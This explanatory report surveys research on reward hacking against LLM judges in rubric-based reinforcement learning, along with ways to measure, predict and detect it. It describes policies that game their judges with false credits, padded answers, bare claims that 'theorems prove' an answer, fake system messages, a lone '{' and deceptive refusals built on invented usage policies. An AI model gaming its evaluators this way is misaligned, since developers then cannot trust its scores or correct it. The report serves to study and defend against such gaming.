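A single score makes it hard to see which of the judge's errors a policy has learned to exploit. Rubrics make this easier because the judge marks each criterion separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed individual criteria through training at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations.

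One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of a prompt's criteria that the training judge marked as met. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, with all other settings the same. The larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, is more accurate but costs substantially more to run, which is one reason developers still train against weak judges.

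A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts played no part in training, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's comes from the judges and not from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues summarised the gap as an exploitation rate:

1. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test prompts.
2. The researchers find the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous check.
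3. They count a new credit as false if all three panel judges reject it.
4. They divide the total weight of the false new credits by the total weight of all new credits.

As a formula, this is:

- exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 4 and 3, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with a weight of 4. The exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. If only two of the three panel judges reject a credit, it doesn't count as false, so the rate can understate exploitation.

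| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rate can be as high as 39%, even though the judge agrees with the panel 83% of the time, because the original policy met few of the criteria. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the panel accepted 30% of criteria, the judge would credit 23.2% correctly and 10.3% wrongly, so 31% of its credits would be false. The same calculation gives 15% for gpt-oss-120b. Ordinary judging errors can therefore explain much of the starting rate, but not its rise to 65%.

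The rate covers only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean that most of the policy's score is false. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer. If a policy gains 61 real credits and 39 false ones early in training, and later gains 21 real and 39 false, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the number of new false credits stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues say that training produces more of the same mistakes, which suggests that false credits did become more frequent, but the rate alone isn't enough to show this.

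The panel's own scores show a milder decline. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, they went from 0.30 to 0.36 and then to 0.35. The policy kept most of its improvement, at least as measured by the rubric. The training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it, and so gave no sign that the useful part of training was over. (An early-warning measure based on the policy's own probabilities did.)

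### The check on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. (The paper says that the first policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply 19%.)

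Using larger policies didn't prevent the problem. In repeats of the medical run using GPT-4o-mini, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In 36% of the 53,447 false credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one recommendation but not the required second one. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but didn't state, or stated without the required explanation. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the three kinds of error occurred in almost the same proportions.

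### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b with the original policy. When a panel of three models graded the answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the original policy on 78.4% of prompts.

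The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, which gave the policy more room both to meet inclusion criteria and to make false statements.

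Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics that put more weight on avoiding errors, which would be a direct test. Such rubrics are also hard to write, because the writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead.

A better judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But none of the four trained policies beat the original when the judges had no rubric. The closest, the science policy trained against gpt-oss-120b, won 37.6% of comparisons.

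In the rubric-free comparison, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions probably lowered the trained policy's overall rating, but they don't explain why the judges also found more incorrect claims in the longer answers.

The same conflict appears on HealthBench, where the policy's rubric score rose by about half, but rubric-free judges rated its answers to the same prompts slightly lower overall than the original policy's (4.41 compared with 4.64). The fall was smaller than on the training rubrics, perhaps because HealthBench gives more weight (22.5%) to avoiding errors and unwanted content. The HealthBench scores therefore support the claim that a better judge produces fewer false credits, but they don't establish that the answers improved.

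### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to improve a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, tested whether this makes a judge safer to train against. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce the scores of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these fine-tuned judges gave a score directly, while others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained policies against the fine-tuned judges, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

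When policies were trained against judges that scored directly, their gold scores showed the familiar rise and fall. Most policies eventually got 9 out of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores dropped sharply. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but every policy was overoptimised by the end of training.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The cause was the deceptive refusals described earlier, which appeared in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but could not counter the trick.

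The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares each answer with one from a baseline model. One policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on a set of harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%. Policies that started from the two other base models scored lower.

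A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict well what happened in training. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when two judges agree perfectly.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, scores directly | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14 billion, scores directly using the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
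| 8 billion, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Reaches a high level through deception |
| 8 billion, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Reaches a high level through deception |

Agreement alone would give a developer little basis for choosing between these judges. The important difference was whether the judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Judges trained on shorter versions of that reasoning generally led to lower gold scores.

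Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning can be critical. But the gold scores may also have risen because the two judges were so similar. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may inherit its weaknesses, and a policy that learns to exploit the copy can then exploit the original. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, also overrated the same kind of outputs.

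The gold judge in this study is the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their more reliable training judge. Their policies trained for fewer than 500 steps and showed no upward trend in exploitation. The two set-ups differ too much to compare step by step, and a judge that marks separate criteria may be harder to game than one that gives a single overall score. Still, policies in the Meta and Yale study improved only slowly for several hundred steps before they learned to deceive the judge, so a stable period early in training is weak evidence that a judge will remain reliable later.

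### Why the evaluation needs a different judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking by treating a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Suppose training raises the judge's average score by 3 points, 1 from quality and 2 from bias. If the same judge then evaluates the trained model, it will measure a gain of 3 points. An evaluator that shares half of the bias will measure a gain of 2, and one that shares none of it will measure a gain of 1.

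*Judging the Judges* (2026) gives an idea of how large the shared part can be. The study trained policies against various judges and scored the policies' HealthBench answers with GPT-4o-mini. GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, then graded the same answers.

| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
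| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

GLM scored all five policies lower than GPT-4o-mini did, by an average of 4.1 points for the two trained against OpenAI models and 1.3 points for the other three. The difference of 2.8 points is a rough estimate of GPT-4o-mini's bias towards policies trained against its own family of models. This was enough to change the conclusion, because the policies trained with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek were practically tied on GPT-4o-mini's scores, but the DeepSeek one led by at least 2.4 points on GLM's.

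Gains can also persist when a different judge grades the policies. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) first evaluated its training method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then regraded the same policies with GPT-4.1. The method still came first on all four benchmarks, ahead of a 235-billion-parameter judge with fixed rubrics by 3.4 to 13.0 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from a quirk of DeepSeek's. The regrading is weaker evidence that they didn't come from errors many models share, since GPT-4.1 was also the judge that the Llama policies deceived on Arena-Hard.

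Some researchers now use separate judges for training and evaluation from the start. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a caregiving agent based on a Qwen model, with a much larger Qwen model as the training judge and Claude Opus 4.7 as the main evaluator. Because the agent and its training judge were both Qwen models, the researchers also had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore the final agent to check whether the reward reflected good caregiving or only Qwen's stylistic preferences.

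Changing the model is only part of the separation. A judge from another developer may have learned from the same gold labels, as the fine-tuned judges did in the Meta and Yale study, and it may be working from the same incomplete rubric. The Scale AI results suggest what each kind of evaluation can find:

| Evaluation after training | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The training judge with the training rubric | Neither the judge's errors nor gaps in the rubric |
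| Different judges with the training rubric | Errors in how the training judge applied the rubric |
| Different judges without the rubric | Those errors, and qualities that the rubric left out |

A developer who had used only the panel and the rubric would have concluded that training against gpt-oss-120b was a clear success.

The developer also has to keep the evaluation judge out of the training loop. If they use it to decide when to stop training or to pick the best of many runs, its score for the chosen model will be too high, as with any score used for selection.

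### What if the gold standard is wrong?

All these studies use models to measure true quality, at least for their main results. An example from Gao and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They asked a policy what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a small judge to pick the best of n answers. With n = 10, the small judge picked "A sponge", which solves the riddle and got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which the gold judge correctly scored lower, at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. One riddle is weak evidence about average results, but any experiment based on this gold judge would count the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

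The panel in the rubric study also agreed with experts only about as well as the training judge gpt-oss-120b did. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models with medical and science experts on roughly 3,000 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

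The experts therefore support the ranking of the two training judges, but they put the judges closer together than the panel does. They also don't settle whether the panel or gpt-oss-120b was right when the panel rejected a credit that gpt-oss-120b gave, so some of the 15–28% of new credits counted as false in those runs may be the panel's mistakes. The comparison used different rubrics and answers from older models, so it can't show how accurate the panel was on the trained policies' answers.

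A gold judge can share the training judge's blind spots and also have its own biases, such as scoring long answers lower. A fall in its scores may then partly reflect a change in the model's style rather than a drop in quality.

Gold scores rose and then fell in experiments with different gold judges, policies and training methods, and more capable training judges usually delayed or reduced the fall. That pattern is unlikely to come entirely from errors in the gold judges. The exact position of a peak is much less certain, and a steadily rising gold score doesn't prove that quality is improving. In the Meta and Yale study, reasoning judges would have looked like a solution to overoptimisation if gold scores had been the only evidence.

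People had to read the outputs to find the deception. When a policy uses the same trick in almost every answer, they need to read only a few. But if only 5% of answers contain a flaw they would recognise, they need to read 59 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, or about 300 if the rate is 1%.

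## Can exploitation of a judge be predicted or detected?

Developers can find an exploit by reading a policy's outputs, but only after the policy has learned it. They would prefer to know before training which of the judge's errors the policy is likely to exploit, or at least to notice early in the run. The usual check before training is to measure the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, but accuracy only weakly predicts how well a judge will work as a reward.

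### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares asking a judge for a true-or-false answer on each criterion in a rubric with asking the same judge for a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small Qwen policies with each format, using two different judges, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results on four medical and scientific test sets. Training with ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but greater accuracy doesn't explain why.

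| Training judge | Accuracy with ratings instead of true or false | Comparisons that ratings won |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Lower in all four settings | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Higher in three of four settings | 3 of 8 |

Ratings probably won because they produced fewer ties. A true-or-false judge gives the same reward to an answer that barely meets a criterion and one that meets it fully. Ratings can separate the two, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from.

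The evidence is modest. If the formats were equally good, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time, and many of the gaps were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The test grader also comes from the same family as gpt-oss-20b, so a format that taught a policy more of that judge's preferences might score better on the test.

The judge's accuracy still matters. When the judge marked all of a prompt's criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and the resulting policies did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. But ties also became more common, so the study can't show how much of the loss came from lower accuracy and how much from ties.

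### Exposure

A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't show which of its errors a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict this. Their judges decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference answer. Judges of this kind sometimes accept text that contains no answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

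A policy can learn one of these patterns only if it produces the pattern and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as the share of the policy's answers that contain the pattern, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on those answers. Exposure multiplied by the number of answers per training step gives the number of times the judge is expected to reward the pattern in each step.

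The table shows two of their runs, both with 256 answers per step and the same judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct.

| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
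| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In both runs, the pattern the policy exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is the number of times per step the policy writes a pattern multiplied by the share of those answers the judge accepts. In run A, the policy initially writes the "advanced algorithms" pattern about 5.5 times per step (256 × 0.0213), and the judge accepts 61% of those answers, which gives 3.3 rewards per step. The judge is more easily fooled by the claim about theorems, but the policy writes it too rarely for that to matter at first, and it exploited the "advanced algorithms" pattern first. In run B, the policy exploited the claim about theorems first, even though the fake system message was more common.

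### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of patterns. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, naturally produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers, and they rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at all three. How often a policy produced a pattern therefore didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

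The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps:

- 24 runs combined four judges, the three starting policies, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy.
- 9 runs tested three more judges on the hard problems.
- 3 control runs used policies with no seeded patterns.

The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, supplied the gold labels by comparing each final answer with the reference. The checker agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 answers. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that contained it and passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

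Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares exposure, recorded before training, with simpler predictors. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen exploited pattern a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was calculated on the first 24 runs.

| Predictor | First exploit named correctly | AUROC |
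|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Share of answers alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't distinguish patterns | 0.379 |

False-positive rate alone has a high AUROC, probably because there are many patterns that judges almost never accept, and these are easy to rule out. It is much worse at choosing among the patterns that a judge accepts.

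Accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing. If anything, policies exploited the more accurate judges more often. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was made from was 93.3% accurate, and policies exploited it in one of three runs. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it was made from. The comparison covers only four judges, so it doesn't show that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit. The most accurate of the four, xVerify-0.5B-I, almost never accepted any of the patterns, and no policy exploited it.

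Runs A and B come from a further set of six, each seeded with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that the prediction from exposure conflicted with that from either the false-positive rate or the share of answers. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

### When exploitation starts

In the main runs, a pattern took over after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. The time this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure halved it. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula to the first exploits:

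- log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(rewards per step)

For run A, with 3.3 rewards per step, this predicts that exploitation will begin at about step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. It began at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began earlier than predicted but within the 90% range.

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's normalisation helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers to a problem, an accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This is about 1.9 at the 20% acceptance rate typical of the hard problems and about 0.7 at the 64% typical of the easy ones, so an answer that fools the judge moves the policy much further on a hard problem. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources,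 so difficulty may not be the only cause.

GRPO also reinforces a trick only if it earns more than the policy's average answer. Suppose the judge accepts a trick half the time. GRPO will reinforce the trick if the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but discourage it if the judge accepts 65%. A score that takes this into account reached an AUROC of 0.993, mainly by correctly predicting that common tricks would fail on easy problems.

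### After the first exploit

Exposure predicts which exploit takes over first, but not which one dominates at the end. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took over later, even though it had started with only 0.9 to 1.5 rewards per step. In all three, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Once most answers contain a trick that passes 61% of the time, a trick that passes 90% of the time has an advantage, as long as the policy still produces it occasionally. A flaw that seems too rare to matter before training can therefore become the main problem later.

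Blocking a known trick may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, automatically rejecting one pattern in each. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally won, a different one took over, and the first exploit appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly identified the winning pattern in three of the four repeated runs, while false-positive rate did not identify it in any.

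The study has important limits. It used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and in the main runs the seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Without seeding, the patterns together would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted them all. At that rate, the timing formula would predict exploitation at around step 10,000, though that is far outside the range it was fitted to. The control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

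An exposure audit also covers only the patterns that someone thought to look for. The policies that learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b with invented usage policies found the trick after several hundred training steps, and an auditor probably wouldn't have thought to check for it.

### A testbed with known biases

Exploitation is hard to study with ordinary judges because they have many biases at once and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a testbed that avoids both problems by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. Answers with the feature receive a bonus of 0.5. The policy receives only the total reward, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

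They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. In separate runs, the bonus rewarded the policy for particular words, a particular format, blessings, or praise for its own answer. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The damage could be large. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

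Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The researchers link the timing to whether good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones and below 1 if it is less common.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts |
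|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |

Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. If good answers often contain the feature, ordinary learning makes it more common, and the bonus then reinforces it further. Exposure measured on the starting policy doesn't include this effect.

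The paper also describes a detector, a language-model agent that reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores in the training log, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread. With its best underlying model, the agent found exploitation in all six runs and placed the start an average of 20 steps from the reference point. A simpler monitor, which reviewed the policy's reasoning one step at a time, missed exploitation in three of the six.

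All six of those runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each also had a single, fairly visible bias. The agent may be worse at recognising a policy that slowly becomes less accurate, because doing so requires identifying which statements are false.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different warning signal for training with rubrics, which uses neither gold labels nor a second judge. The self-internalization gap measures how differently the policy writes when it can and can't see the rubric:

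1. The policy answers each of 300 test prompts ten times with the rubric in its instructions.
2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to those answers with the rubric in view.
3. They calculate it again for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the second figure minus the first, averaged over all the answers.

If the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write more as it would with the rubric. The gap should stop closing when training no longer teaches the policy to meet the criteria.

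In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 over training. Both tend to rise during training, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so a better test is whether they peak together. They peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run, whereas the training judge's score always peaked at or near the end.

The researchers also tested the signal on medical policies of three sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini. Stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked. The signal worked, but it preserved only a little more quality because the panel's scores were so flat near their peak. Stopping earlier would also have saved computing time.

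The panel's scores for the answers written with the rubric stayed steady, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. A decline in those answers would have made the gap misleading, but it doesn't explain why the gap closed. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

A more serious weakness is that the gap can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. When the judge was gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the original policy. A developer relying on the gap would have continued training. Computing the gap also requires access to the policy's probabilities, and the evidence comes from one run per configuration.

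### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that policies can tolerate a lot of random judging error during training. They trained models to write short Python programs and used unit tests to decide whether the programs worked. They corrupted the test results in various ways during training, but measured the final policy with the correct results.

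In the main experiment, they reversed every verdict in a randomly chosen share of GRPO groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct verdicts. At 30% it was about 2 points behind, and at 40% its performance dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

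A short calculation explains why the policy still learns. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times its correct value. With 20% of groups reversed, 60% of the signal remains, and it points in the right direction. At 50%, nothing remains. (The calculation ignores GRPO's clipping rule.)

Other types of error did more damage, as the average test score, from 0 to 1, shows. The untrained policy scored 0.487.

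| Source of the training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All verdicts reversed in 10% of groups | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Verdicts reversed for 10% of individual answers | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| AI judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| AI judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Reversing individual answers is worse than reversing whole groups at the same error rate, probably because it scrambles the order of the answers within a group. But most of these settings had only one or two runs.

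The smaller AI judge caused a much larger loss. The policy's score on the real tests peaked early and then declined, while the judge's score kept rising. Plesner and colleagues say this is consistent with overoptimisation, although they don't identify a specific exploit. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones.

The random errors in this study were drawn afresh each time the policy saw a problem, so no way of writing a program could make them more likely. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. Consider two judges that each accept 10% of a policy's wrong answers:

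- The first accepts each wrong answer with a 10% chance, whatever it contains. However the policy changes its wrong answers, it can't push that rate above 10%, so the only way to score higher is to give more right answers.
- The second accepts a wrong answer only if it begins with "Thought process:", which 10% of them do at first. If the policy learns to begin every answer that way, the judge will accept all of its wrong answers.

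Both judges would have the same false-positive rate on a fixed test. The evidence that policies tolerate noise therefore applies only to the first judge.

Rerunning a judge on the same answers can help separate random errors from persistent ones, because a random error will often disappear on the second attempt. A persistent error may still be harmless if it depends on a quirk of one prompt. It becomes exploitable when the policy can reproduce its cause across many prompts, so the developer needs to look for features that the wrongly accepted answers share.

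### What to label before and during training

Before training, the most useful answers to label are those that the exact starting policy gives to the training prompts. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, different starting policies exploited different flaws in the same judge, so a test set of other models' answers could have exposed the wrong flaw. Hard prompts should be labelled first, because a trick the judge accepts has the largest effect on them.

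The developer needs far fewer labels if they check only answers that the judge accepts. In the main experiment, every pattern that became an exploit received at least 1.92 rewards per step, or 0.75% of the step's 256 answers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a pattern at this minimum rate, the developer would have to label about 400 randomly chosen answers. If the judge accepts 20% of all answers, the pattern makes up 3.75% of the accepted ones, and labelling about 80 of those is enough. Finding three examples, which makes a shared feature easier to notice, would take about 170 accepted answers.

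The developer doesn't need an expert to test the judge on known tricks. An answer consisting of "{" is always wrong, so the developer can submit it to the judge on several hundred prompts and count how often it passes. This also identifies tricks that the policy rarely uses but the judge often accepts, which could become common later in training. The developer can then search the policy's outputs for those tricks at every checkpoint.

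During training, labels are most useful on what has changed. If the judge grades with a rubric, the developer can label the criteria it has newly credited. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of these new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65%. Labelling about 55 new credits at each of two checkpoints would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, if the expert's verdicts matched the panel's. If the judge gives a single overall score, the developer can instead label the highest-scoring answers and compare them with earlier answers to the same prompts.

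The first check should come before exploitation is likely to start. For a pattern earning three rewards per step, the timing formula suggests checking by about step 50. Later checks can follow a regular schedule until training ends. An extra check can be added whenever the self-internalization gap stops shrinking or a log-reading agent reports a possible shortcut.

Two smaller samples cover what these targeted ones miss. Experts should compare some answers from the current and original policies without seeing the rubric, to catch problems the rubric omits. They should also label a random sample that includes answers the judge rejected. Targeted samples are chosen to contain more errors than usual, so only the random sample can show whether the policy's average quality is still rising.

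## How much do more gold preference labels improve a trained model?

A few hundred gold labels can show that a judge is failing, but improving the judge takes many more, because the developer has to refit it on them. A judge fitted to more comparisons makes fewer errors, so the developer can optimise a policy further against it before the policy's quality starts to fall. The returns diminish quickly. In the best available theory and experiments, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 helps somewhat less than going from 1,000 to 10,000, despite taking ten times as many extra labels.

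### A ceiling set by labels and optimisation

Aouad and colleagues calculate the most that M comparisons can improve a policy in a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and one answer's reward gives no information about another's. For each prompt, a random share p of all answers is relevant, and the policy must choose among those. The starting policy ignores quality, so it earns the average reward. The developer chooses which pairs to compare before seeing any labels. Whatever the developer then does with the labels, the expected gain over the starting policy has a ceiling:

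- gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, in nats, and the logarithm is natural. The smaller of the two quantities in the curly brackets sets the ceiling. The table gives the ceiling for p = 0.01 when K is large enough not to affect it.

| Comparisons (M) | Useful divergence, log(1 + 2pM) | Ceiling on the gain | Best-of-n with that divergence |
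|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ | n = 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ | n = 545 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | n = 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | n = 54,000 |

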